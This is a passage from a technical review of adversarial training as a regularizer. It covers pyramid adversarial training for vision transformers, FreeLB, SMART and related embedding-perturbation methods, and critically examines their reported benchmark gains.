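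Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, did get a gain on top of strong augmentation. They reasoned that a pixel-by-pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object in the image, while a change in brightness can alter every pixel a great deal and leave the object recognizable. Their attack therefore adds perturbations at several scales:

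$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\left(x + \sum_{s} m_s \cdot \text{clip}_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\right)$$

At scale *s*, all the pixels in each *s* × *s* square share one perturbation per colour. The inner clip limits each perturbation to the budget ε, the multiplier *m*ₛ enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the pixels within their normal range. The squares are 32, 16 and 1 pixels wide, with multipliers of 20, 10 and 1, and the budget is 6/255. The attack can shift a 32-pixel-wide square by up to 120/255, nearly half the brightness range, but can add at most 6/255 of fine detail.

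Herrmann and colleagues also changed how dropout works in mixed training. Usually, training drops random units for clean images but uses the whole network for adversarial ones, so the adversarial updates train the full network used at test time, while the clean updates train only parts of it. They argued that this favours robustness over clean accuracy. Their *matched dropout* uses the same reduced network for the attack and both losses. They did the same for *stochastic depth*, which skips random layers during training.

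The clean accuracies for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| Perturbation | 224-pixel images | After fine-tuning on 384-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.92 | 81.44 |
| Random pyramid | 80.06 | 81.42 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42 | 82.24 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | 83.26 |

Training with the pyramid attack raised accuracy by about 1.8 points at both sizes, while the random version raised it by almost nothing. The ordinary pixel attack also helped, although a similar attack had slightly lowered accuracy in Rebuffi and colleagues' fully shared transformer. Herrmann and colleagues used matched dropout and aimed the attack at a random wrong label, and either choice could explain the difference.

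Separate parameters are therefore not essential for a gain, but they may increase it. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 83.14% accuracy for a fully shared transformer trained with the pyramid attack, and 83.62% for a mixture of separate tokens trained with the same attack.

### One perturbation for the whole dataset

With five attack steps, pyramid training takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, the same as AdvProp. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about twice as much as ordinary training by learning one perturbation shared by all images. The backward pass that updates the network also gives the gradient for the perturbation, so the attack needs no extra passes. The remaining extra computation comes from training on two versions of each image.

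On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, the results were:

| Training | Hours on 8 GPUs | Weak augmentation (%) | Strong augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 72.90 | 79.85 |
| Pyramid, three steps | 61.8 | 74.68 | 80.19 |
| Pyramid, five steps | 88.9 | 74.18 | 80.10 |
| Universal pyramid | 26.6 | 74.87 | 80.28 |

The universal version did best on clean images, but the three-step and five-step versions did better on most of the altered test sets. The universal version's gain fell from almost 2 points to 0.4 with strong augmentation, which again suggests that adversarial images and ordinary edits provide some of the same benefit.

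The pyramid was necessary for this gain. A universal perturbation without it gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training at every budget reported. Dropping the clean loss lowered accuracy to 78.1%. The strength of the attack mattered much less. The universal perturbation caused far fewer errors during training than attacks tailored to each image, so a perturbation can evidently improve clean accuracy without being close to the worst case.

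### What would settle the question

The evidence is strongly against separate means and variances as the main reason AdvProp works, but several later papers still assume that they are. *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) treats the different statistics as a shift between domains, and *DisCoPatch* (2025) describes the different distributions as an obstacle for batch norm. *DAT* (2024), a defence, uses separate norms for original images and images recombined in the frequency domain, rather than for clean and adversarial images. Each set of norms also handles the adversarial versions of its images.

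The two-task hypothesis fits the results better, but it is still loosely defined. Merchant and colleagues gained 0.3 points by giving heavily edited images their own normalization, though neither heavy nor light edits require the model to resist attacks. If any difference between two sets of images counts as a difference in task, the hypothesis predicts very little. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the lost clean accuracy to features that are hard to learn from adversarial images, which could be true under either hypothesis.

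A useful next step would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' four-way comparison on ImageNet with ResNets and EfficientNets, using AdvProp's perturbation budgets of 1 to 4. Each version would need several training runs because many of the gains are smaller than a percentage point.

A second experiment could distinguish the two hypotheses more directly by replacing the adversarial images with noisy ones that shift the batch statistics by the same amount. If different statistics cause the problem, mixed training should lower clean accuracy just as much with noise, and separate normalization should restore it. If the cause is a conflict between accuracy and robustness, noise should lower clean accuracy much less, and separate normalization should help less.

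## FreeLB: perturbing word embeddings during fine-tuning

An attack on an image can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, but an attack on text can't change a word slightly, only replace it. Adversarial training for language models therefore usually perturbs *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words or word pieces inside the model. FreeLB does this during *fine-tuning*, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for one task.

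### Why the perturbation goes into the embeddings

A language model first looks up an embedding, typically a few hundred numbers, for each token in the text. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, as it does for the pixels of an image, so PGD works on them with little modification.

Searching over real words is much harder. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of *m* words with *n* candidate replacements for each has (n + 1)ᵐ possible versions. For 20 words with five candidates each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. A replacement can also change the correct answer, and a program can't reliably detect when this happens.

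A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any word, so no one could write a sentence that produces the perturbed input. An attacker can supply words but presumably can't access the embeddings. For these reasons, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, proposed their method only as a regularizer and described it as "no longer intended as a defense".

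In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argued that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one limited to real text. This is true only if the attacker can change an embedding enough to turn it into that of another word. *SemRoDe* (2024) reports that, with many attack steps, a later variant called FreeLB++ moved embeddings close to those of other word pieces, which were not always synonyms. Training with too many steps gave worse results.

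### Text classification in 2016

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They pretrained it as a language model, then used the mixed loss and a one-step attack to train it to classify texts. The attack perturbed all the embeddings in a text under a single L2 budget.

A model can defeat a perturbation of its word embeddings by making the embeddings larger. If every embedding becomes 100 times longer, a perturbation of fixed length is 100 times smaller relative to them. Rescaling the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary prevents this. Common words count for more when the mean and variance are calculated.

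The test errors, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |

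These gains came on top of pretraining and dropout, two strong regularizers already in the baseline. On IMDB, adversarial training classified 295 more of the 25,000 test reviews correctly than the baseline did, a far larger gain than random perturbations gave with the same labelled reviews. The exception was VAT on Rotten Tomatoes, where there were fewer than 10,000 short labelled texts and nearly eight million unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the smoothness penalty had outweighed the labelled loss.

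Adversarial training also changed the embeddings in a way that suited the task. Language-model pretraining gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", which both describe films. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", but after adversarial training it was the 19th. If two words with opposite meanings are close together, a small perturbation can turn one into the other and reverse the correct label, so training pushes them apart.

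### PGD, "free" training and stale gradients

PGD training with *K* attack steps takes *K* + 1 forward-backward passes for each update. The attack passes could also supply parameter gradients with almost no extra computation, but PGD training doesn't use them.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses these gradients, as Fast AdvProp did later. Its method updates both the perturbation and the parameters after every pass. It trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and reduces the number of epochs to match. On CIFAR-10 with eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher, and clean accuracy about one point lower.

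The drawback of this saving is that the model's parameters change before it trains on a new perturbation, so the perturbation was chosen to harm the previous version of the model. Zhu and colleagues called this the "stale gradient" problem and expected it to be worse with large steps.

### How FreeLB works

FreeLB keeps the parameters fixed until the attack is over, but saves the parameter gradients along the way. Each training step works as follows:

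1. Add a small random perturbation, δ₀, to the embeddings of each text in the batch.
2. Run the perturbed embeddings through the model and compute gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation.
3. Add 1/*K* of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, and return it to the budget if it has gone outside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been *K* passes, then update the parameters once, using the total.

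With *g* as the gradient for the perturbation, step 4 is

$$\delta_t = \Pi\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

The norm is the L2 length of the perturbation across all the embeddings in the text. Dividing *g* by its length makes every step α long, but the changes are still larger where the slopes are steeper.

FreeLB takes *K* passes, one fewer than PGD training, so it is "free" only by comparison with PGD. On GLUE, *K* was 2 or 3, so fine-tuning took two or three times as much computation as usual. This can still make FreeLB impractical. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, FreeLB scored the same as a simpler penalty on inconsistent predictions, and the team dropped it when they moved to a larger model.

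### The averaged objective

Ordinary PGD training minimizes the loss at one perturbation per example, the last one the attack finds. FreeLB approximately minimizes an average over the whole path:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_t \in I_t} L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)\right]$$

Here *X* stands for the embeddings of a text, and *I*ₜ is the set of perturbations within both the budget and a distance of αt from the random start. The result resembles training on a batch *K* times larger, hence the "LB" (large batch) in the name. Zhu and colleagues argued that a model should generalize better if it tolerates perturbations of several sizes.

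The sum begins at *t* = 0, where *I*ₜ contains only the random start, so the first term trains the model on randomly perturbed embeddings. The loss never includes the unaltered text. The last attack step doesn't affect the parameters, because no pass follows it. On the four largest GLUE tasks, where *K* was 2, half of each update therefore came from random noise and half from a one-step attack.

For RTE, one of the smaller tasks, FreeLB used a budget of 0.15, a step size of 0.03 and three passes. The random start has a typical length of 0.087, and the model trains at that point and at two more, up to 0.03 and 0.06 from the start. All three points normally stay inside the budget. The procedure is much milder than the multi-step attacks used to build robust image classifiers.

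FreeLB keeps the same units switched off for all *K* passes, like the matched dropout that Herrmann and colleagues later used for images. If the dropped units changed between passes, each attack step would target a slightly different network from the one that trains on the result. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median score was 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.3 with FreeLB when the dropped units changed between passes, and 71.1 when they stayed the same.

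### Results on GLUE

GLUE is a set of nine English language-understanding tasks that researchers widely used to rank models from about 2018 to 2020. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, then one of the best pretrained language models, five times per task with different random seeds. For five tasks they also ran their own ordinary fine-tuning with five seeds. The table gives medians on the development sets, with standard deviations in brackets:

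| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 67.57 (1.30) | 71.12 (0.90) | 3.55 | 0.8 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 85.61 (1.67) | 88.13 (1.21) | 2.52 | 1.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.69 (0.54) | 91.42 (0.72) | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 | 0.2 |

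The last column assumes roughly normal variation between runs, which makes the standard error of a five-run median about 0.54 times the standard deviation. The gains on CoLA and STS-B are about four times their standard errors, so they clearly exceed seed noise. The gain on RTE is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably does too. The gains on MRPC and SST-2 could easily be noise.

The gain on RTE is uncertain for reasons besides seed noise. The development set has fewer than 300 examples, so a gain of 2.5 points is about seven more correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also chose the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps separately for each task, which gave FreeLB extra chances to fit these particular examples.

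The gains for RoBERTa were much smaller on the hidden test sets, which are a better guide. An ensemble of seven FreeLB models per task scored 88.8 overall, compared with 88.5 for the earlier RoBERTa entry. On CoLA the score rose only from 67.8 to 68.0. Ensembling may have hidden some of the benefit, since averaging several models also reduces overfitting, but a single submission with no estimate of how much the score varies isn't enough to establish a gain of 0.3.

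BERT-base, a smaller and older model, improved more, from 78.3 to 79.4. It gained 1.1 points on MNLI, a larger task of the same kind as RTE, but its accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, are weaker still. With FreeLB, RoBERTa's test accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.2%, a difference of about one question. The 72.2% came from the FreeLB model with the best test score, while the model with the best development score reached only 71.84% on the test.

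Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, later tested FreeLB on BERT-base over five runs per task. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.5%, close to the original gain, and the score on QQP, a set of paired questions, rose from 71.6 to 73.1. But the average over five other tasks rose only from 56.3 to 56.4, and accuracy on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 65.3% to 62.8%. FreeLB's gains on MNLI and QQP therefore look repeatable, but they aren't a general improvement in language understanding.

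### Does smoothness explain the gains?

Zhu and colleagues reported that FreeLB made models smoother in embedding space, and that smoothness was positively correlated with generalization. To measure it, they used a 2,000-step PGD attack to find the largest rise in loss near each development example, counting only examples that every model classified correctly. They compared one model per method on three tasks. Losses here are medians, in units of 0.0001:

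| Task | Training | Clean loss | Largest rise in loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 4.5 | 5.1 | 86.69 |
| RTE | PGD | 6.2 | 4.7 | 87.41 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 4.1 | 3.0 | 89.21 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 5.2 | 6.1 | 69.91 |
| CoLA | PGD | 436.1 | 128.2 | 70.84 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 7.2 | 1.4 | 71.40 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 19 | 102 | 91.67 |
| MRPC | PGD | 54 | 57 | 91.17 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 27 | 36 | 91.17 |

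FreeLB's models were the smoothest on all three tasks. The link between smoothness and generalization is much less clear, because only the RTE models fit it fully. On CoLA, the PGD model scored higher than the ordinary model even though its loss rose 21 times as much. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the least smooth and the most accurate. It led by only two of 408 sentence pairs, so this result is hardly evidence that smoothness hurts, but it doesn't support the link either.

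The measure also depends on a model's confidence, not just its smoothness. As in the earlier logistic regression example, the same attack raises the loss much less when a model is confident and correct. The PGD model's clean loss on CoLA was about 84 times the ordinary model's, so some of its apparent roughness may be due to lower confidence.

Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the idea more directly by penalizing the slopes of a model's outputs with respect to its embeddings. When they applied the penalty to the training data, it lowered LLaMA-2-7b's average GLUE score from 86.8 to 85.2 and changed the averages of three OPT models by at most 0.3 points. A penalty on the slopes and curvature of every layer raised LLaMA's average to 87.6, or to 89.5 when they applied it to additional unlabelled text.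 So smoothing a model can improve generalization, but smoothing only its final outputs doesn't do so reliably.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by studying the attack. On MNLI and SST-2, where adversarial training helped, the perturbations strongly changed the vectors that BERT passes to its final classifier. On two tasks where adversarial training did badly, the perturbations raised the loss but changed those vectors much less. They concluded that the attack was mostly fooling the classifier, and that the rest of the model learned little from it. When they redesigned the attack to disturb the vectors as well, the five-task average rose to 58.3. This improvement supports their explanation, though they based it on only four tasks.

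### VILLA, ALUM and FLAG

Three methods from 2020 extended embedding perturbations beyond fine-tuning on text. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA, which applies them to models that take both images and text. VILLA perturbs either the word embeddings or the vectors that a separate network extracts from regions of the image, and adds a smoothness penalty like VAT's. On a set of questions about photographs, using VILLA in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised a model's score from 72.70 to 73.59, compared with 72.82 for fine-tuning with FreeLB alone.

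*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents ALUM, which applies a VAT-style penalty during pretraining. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and often several words would fit, so it makes sense to compare the perturbed prediction with the model's own clean prediction instead of a single correct word. Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and with the penalty for another 500,000. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model scored 85.8% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 85.0% for a BERT pretrained normally for about the same length of time. Extra computation therefore can't explain the gain, though it might explain the FreeLB results on GLUE.

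*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces FLAG, which adapts FreeLB to graphs, where each item has its own features and links to other items. Without a projection step, FLAG raised one network's accuracy at classifying products from 79.45% to 81.76%, averaged over ten seeds. PGD training reached 80.96% and "free" training 79.42%, which supports collecting gradients and updating once.

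Kong and colleagues also suggested that adversarial training tends to help with text and graphs but hurt with images because words and many graph features are discrete, while pixel values are nearly continuous. In a small experiment on a graph of research papers, training with a one-step attack improved accuracy with the original discrete features but lowered it after they added enough random noise to make the features continuous. However, discrete inputs can't be necessary for a gain, because AdvProp improved accuracy on photographs and VILLA still helped when it perturbed only the image features.

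## SMART: a smoothness penalty with small update steps

FreeLB perturbs embeddings to raise the loss on the correct label. SMART (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), another fine-tuning method, perturbs them to change the model's own prediction, as VAT does with images. It also adds a term that discourages large changes to the model. Both parts of the method are meant to prevent overfitting, a serious risk when a model with hundreds of millions of parameters trains on a few thousand labelled examples.

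### The smoothness penalty

SMART adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For *n* training examples with embeddings *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the objective is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\left(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\right)$$

Here *f* is the model's output, x̃ᵢ is the perturbed embedding, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For classification, ℓₛ is the *symmetrized* KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions:

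$$\ell_s(P, Q) = \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

If a perturbation changes a prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the two divergences are 0.226 and 0.311, so the penalty is 0.537. For tasks where the model predicts a number, such as the similarity of two sentences, ℓₛ is the squared difference between the outputs.

When the perturbation is tiny, the two directions are almost equal, so symmetrizing does little more than double VAT's penalty. The choice of norm matters more in practice. Jiang and colleagues used an L∞ budget because a suitable L2 budget depends on how many numbers the embeddings contain, and therefore on the length of the text.

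### The proximal term

The second part of SMART penalizes the model for moving its predictions away from those of a running average of earlier models. Each update aims for

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\left(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\right)$$

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

The *proximal term*, weighted by μ, compares predictions on unaltered text, so it involves no attack. The averaged parameters θ̃ play the same role as in Mean Teacher, the semi-supervised method that competed with VAT.

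In practice, SMART takes only one gradient step towards each minimum, which makes the averaging essential. If the term compared the new model with the previous one instead, each step would start at the previous model, where the divergence and its gradient are zero, so the term would have no effect (ignoring dropout).

β was 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards. With these values, the proximal term holds the model near its starting point on a small dataset like RTE, but mostly discourages sudden changes on a large one like MNLI. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so six epochs in batches of 32 take about 470 updates, after which the starting parameters still account for about 40% of the average. MNLI has 393,000 examples, and the same schedule takes about 74,000 updates. The starting parameters soon disappear from the average, which then covers roughly the last 1,000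 updates.

### One training step

With the published settings, each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts and add random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every coordinate of their embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the clean and noisy predictions. As in VAT, the gradient would be zero without the noise.
3. Divide each text's gradient by its largest absolute value, multiply it by the step size of 10⁻³, and add the result to the noisy embedding.
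4. Clip every coordinate to within ε = 10⁻⁵ of its original value.
5. Update the parameters using the clean loss, the smoothness penalty and the proximal term.
6. Update the running average.

The step size is 100 times the budget, so most of the clipping happens after a coordinate has moved much too far. Ignoring the initial noise, the effect is:

| Slope, relative to the largest | Step before clipping | Final change |
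|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

A 50-token text in BERT-base has 38,400 coordinates. If their slopes followed a normal distribution, about 96% of the coordinates would end at the edge of the budget, in the direction that raises the divergence. Real slopes probably include more extreme values, which would lower that share. Still, the perturbation should be close to a fast gradient sign step that uses the divergence instead of the loss.

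The perturbation is also very small. For a 50-token text in RoBERTa-large, its L2 length is at most 0.0023, while FreeLB's limit on RTE was 0.15.

The released code may not produce this perturbation. One GitHub user reported that the code adds the unscaled gradient step to the noise and then rescales the sum, whereas the published algorithm rescales the gradient first. Another measured the unscaled step at around 10⁻¹³, compared with up to 10⁻⁵ for the noise. Since 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, adding a number 100 million times smaller usually changes nothing. If both users were right and the published experiments used the same code, the "adversarial" perturbation was essentially random noise, which a later method called R3F uses deliberately.

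The reported sensitivity to ε and λ is also puzzling. Jiang and colleagues found that results differed only slightly for ε between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but that the regularization was much too strong when λ was 100 or more. SMART's penalty, like VAT's, grows with the square of the perturbation's size when the perturbation is small, so raising ε tenfold should strengthen it almost as much as raising λ a hundredfold.

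SMART needs three extra forward and backward passes per update. Jiang and colleagues say it takes about three times the usual training time and twice the memory. Using more attack steps improved results only slightly.

### Results on GLUE

SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on the development sets from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, and its CoLA score from 54.7 to 59.1. RoBERTa-large improved from 90.2% to 91.1% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 92.0% on RTE. It scored higher with SMART than with FreeLB on six of eight tasks.

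The RTE gains are uncertain. The development set has 276 examples, so BERT-base's gain of 7.7 points is 21 more correct answers. Jiang and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and values of λ, and reported a single score per task without saying how much scores varied between random seeds. On the hidden test set, RoBERTa with SMART scored 87.9% on RTE, about four points below its development score. Its overall test score was 88.4, almost the same as the 88.5 of an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models. That is a good result for a single model, but we can't tell how much SMART added without the test score of a single ordinary RoBERTa.

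SMART became best known for its result on the GLUE leaderboard. In December 2019, a system called MT-DNN-SMART scored 89.9, just ahead of Google's T5 at 89.7. T5 had 11 billion parameters, about 30 times the 356 million listed for MT-DNN-SMART. But MT-DNN-SMART's score came from a mixture of single models and ensembles, with data augmentation and *multi-task learning*, which trains one model on several tasks together.

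The lead also depended on one task, QNLI, in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. MT-DNN-SMART scored 99.2 on QNLI and T5 scored 96.7, but T5 was slightly ahead on the average of the other eight tasks. The single SMART model, which treated QNLI as ordinary classification, scored only 95.4 on it. Since the other ensembles on the leaderboard all scored around 99, SMART probably wasn't the reason for the 99.2.

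Multi-task learning helped far more than SMART on RTE. It raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 79.1% alone and to 81.2% when combined with SMART. On MNLI, SMART did slightly better, with 85.6% accuracy compared with 85.3% for multi-task learning, and combining the two gave 85.7%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on Adversarial NLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote over three rounds to fool language models. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%, with both versions trained on the same four datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the first round's questions but rose by 5.9 points on the third's. The questions are ordinary sentences, so the gain is evidence of better understanding of difficult text rather than resistance to perturbed embeddings.

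### Removing each part

An ablation with BERT-base shows how much of the improvement depended on the adversarial penalty. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for MRPC, where they match the F1 scores reported elsewhere in the paper (F1 balances missed paraphrases against false ones):

| Training | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
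| SMART | 85.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the proximal term | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 71.2 |

On RTE, removing the smoothness penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one example. The other 7.3 points of the gain remained, so SMART's most impressive improvement on GLUE is poor evidence for adversarial training. On MRPC, another small dataset, 1.8 of the 2.3 points gained also remained.

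The penalty mattered much more on MNLI. Removing it lost 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained, or about 80 of the roughly 10,000 development examples. On QNLI, removing it lost 0.4 of the 0.6 points gained. These improvements are small, but they are more trustworthy than a similar difference on RTE because the datasets are larger.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the smoothness penalty and the proximal term complement each other. That fits MNLI, where the full method did best. On RTE, though, accuracy was just as high without the proximal term, and either part alone gave nearly the whole gain. One explanation is that an ordinary model overfits so badly on RTE's 2,500 examples that almost any reasonable restraint fixes the problem. The proximal term pulls the model strongly towards its starting parameters on small datasets, which would explain why it worked so well alone on RTE and so poorly on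 MNLI.

The SMART runs may also have shared some advantage that the ordinary run lacked, such as better tuning. Repeating all four versions with the same search over settings and many random seeds would distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the attack with random noise of the same size would also help, given the questions about the code.

### Later tests

The most careful later test used far more seeds. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-large 25 times per task with their own implementation of SMART. The table gives means on the development sets, with standard deviations in brackets:

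| Task | Ordinary | SMART | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.13 (1.84) | 72.23 (2.41) | 2.10 | 0.61 |
| MRPC | 87.57 (0.92) | 87.86 (0.63) | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CoLA | 60.54 (1.49) | 63.16 (1.17) | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| STS-B | 89.38 (0.53) | 90.11 (0.33) | 0.73 | 0.12 |

SMART clearly helped on three of the four tasks. The gain on RTE was much smaller than the 7.7 points that Jiang and colleagues reported for BERT-base, although the larger model started from a higher score. The CoLA gain is uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 61.56 for ordinary fine-tuning, which would reduce the gain to 1.60.

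Better ordinary fine-tuning might have narrowed these gaps. Hua and colleagues used the Adam optimizer without its usual bias correction, but cited earlier work in which fine-tuning with that correction and a small learning rate was a strong baseline. Their own method, which penalizes each layer's response to random noise, had a higher mean than SMART on all four tasks.

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested SMART on machine translation using BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations. SMART raised BLEU by 0.7 to 1.2 points on three small datasets and by 0.7 on a large one, but FreeLB did about as well. The paper shares several authors with the original SMART paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

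Zuo and colleagues thought the usual attacks could be too strong for good generalization. On one of the translation datasets, SMART's score fell steadily as they raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.5. Their alternative, SALT, accounts for how a change in the parameters would change the perturbation, which SMART's update ignores. SALT beat SMART by 0.8 to 1.3 points on the small datasets and 0.5 on the large one. But Miyato and colleagues had found that ignoring this dependence improved VAT's accuracy on new data. The two findings come from very different models and tasks, so the best choice may depend on the setting.

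Grosso, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, found no such benefit. They fine-tuned two multilingual models on English-to-French medical text, hoping that SMART would keep the models from forgetting how to translate other material. They kept the smoothness penalty but replaced the proximal term with a form of clipping. With SMART, the two models had medical BLEU scores of 35.93 and 30.3, compared with 36.05 and 33.87 for well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning. Average scores on general text were also slightly lower. But SMART made the results less sensitive to the learning rate, which could be useful when time for tuning is short.

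The least favourable result comes from a small student project and is weak evidence. *BERTer* (Saligram and Lanpouthakoun, 2024) applied the smoothness penalty to a BERT model trained on three tasks. Accuracy at detecting paraphrases rose from 36.9% to 48.5%, but accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 31.4% to 25.3%, and the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.199 to 0.123. The one improvement started from a very poor baseline. Another of the project's models labelled every pair a paraphrase and was 36.8% accurate, so labelling every pair "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 63%, compared with 48.5% for the model with SMART.

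### SiFT and DeBERTa

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, developed by four researchers who had all worked on SMART. It also introduced a variant called *scale-invariant fine-tuning* (SiFT), which normalizes the word embeddings before perturbing them.

Embeddings differ in length, both between words and between models. A perturbation of length 0.1 is 10% of an embedding of length 1 but only 2% of one of length 5, so the same budget can be large for one word and negligible for another. He et al. found that lengths varied more in models with billions of parameters, which made adversarial training unstable. Normalization puts the embeddings on a common scale, so a single budget works better for all of them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had also normalized embeddings in 2016, but to stop the model from reducing the perturbation's effect by making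 its embeddings longer.

The exact calculation is unclear from the description. According to He and colleagues, SiFT turns embeddings into "stochastic vectors", which usually means vectors of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. But they took the idea from layer normalization, which gives each vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

He and colleagues used SiFT to fine-tune the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. In late December 2020, it became the first single model to pass the benchmark's human baseline, with an average score of 89.9 against 89.8. An ensemble reached 90.3 the following month. The single model still scored below the human baseline on five of the eight tasks, but its large lead on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, brought its average above the baseline.

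The DeBERTa paper didn't report a SuperGLUE score without SiFT, so SiFT's contribution to that result is unknown. DeBERTa also had a new way of representing word positions, a larger vocabulary and much more pretraining data than BERT. Any of these could have mattered more than SiFT, which was used only in fine-tuning.

The appendix compares results on GLUE with and without SiFT, though the main text describes SiFT as used only on SuperGLUE. On the development sets, SiFT raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 91.17 to 91.93. Enlarging DeBERTa from 900 million to 1.5 billion parameters had added only 0.31. Scores rose on all eight tasks, but by far the most on RTE, from 93.9% to 96.5%, a difference of about seven examples.

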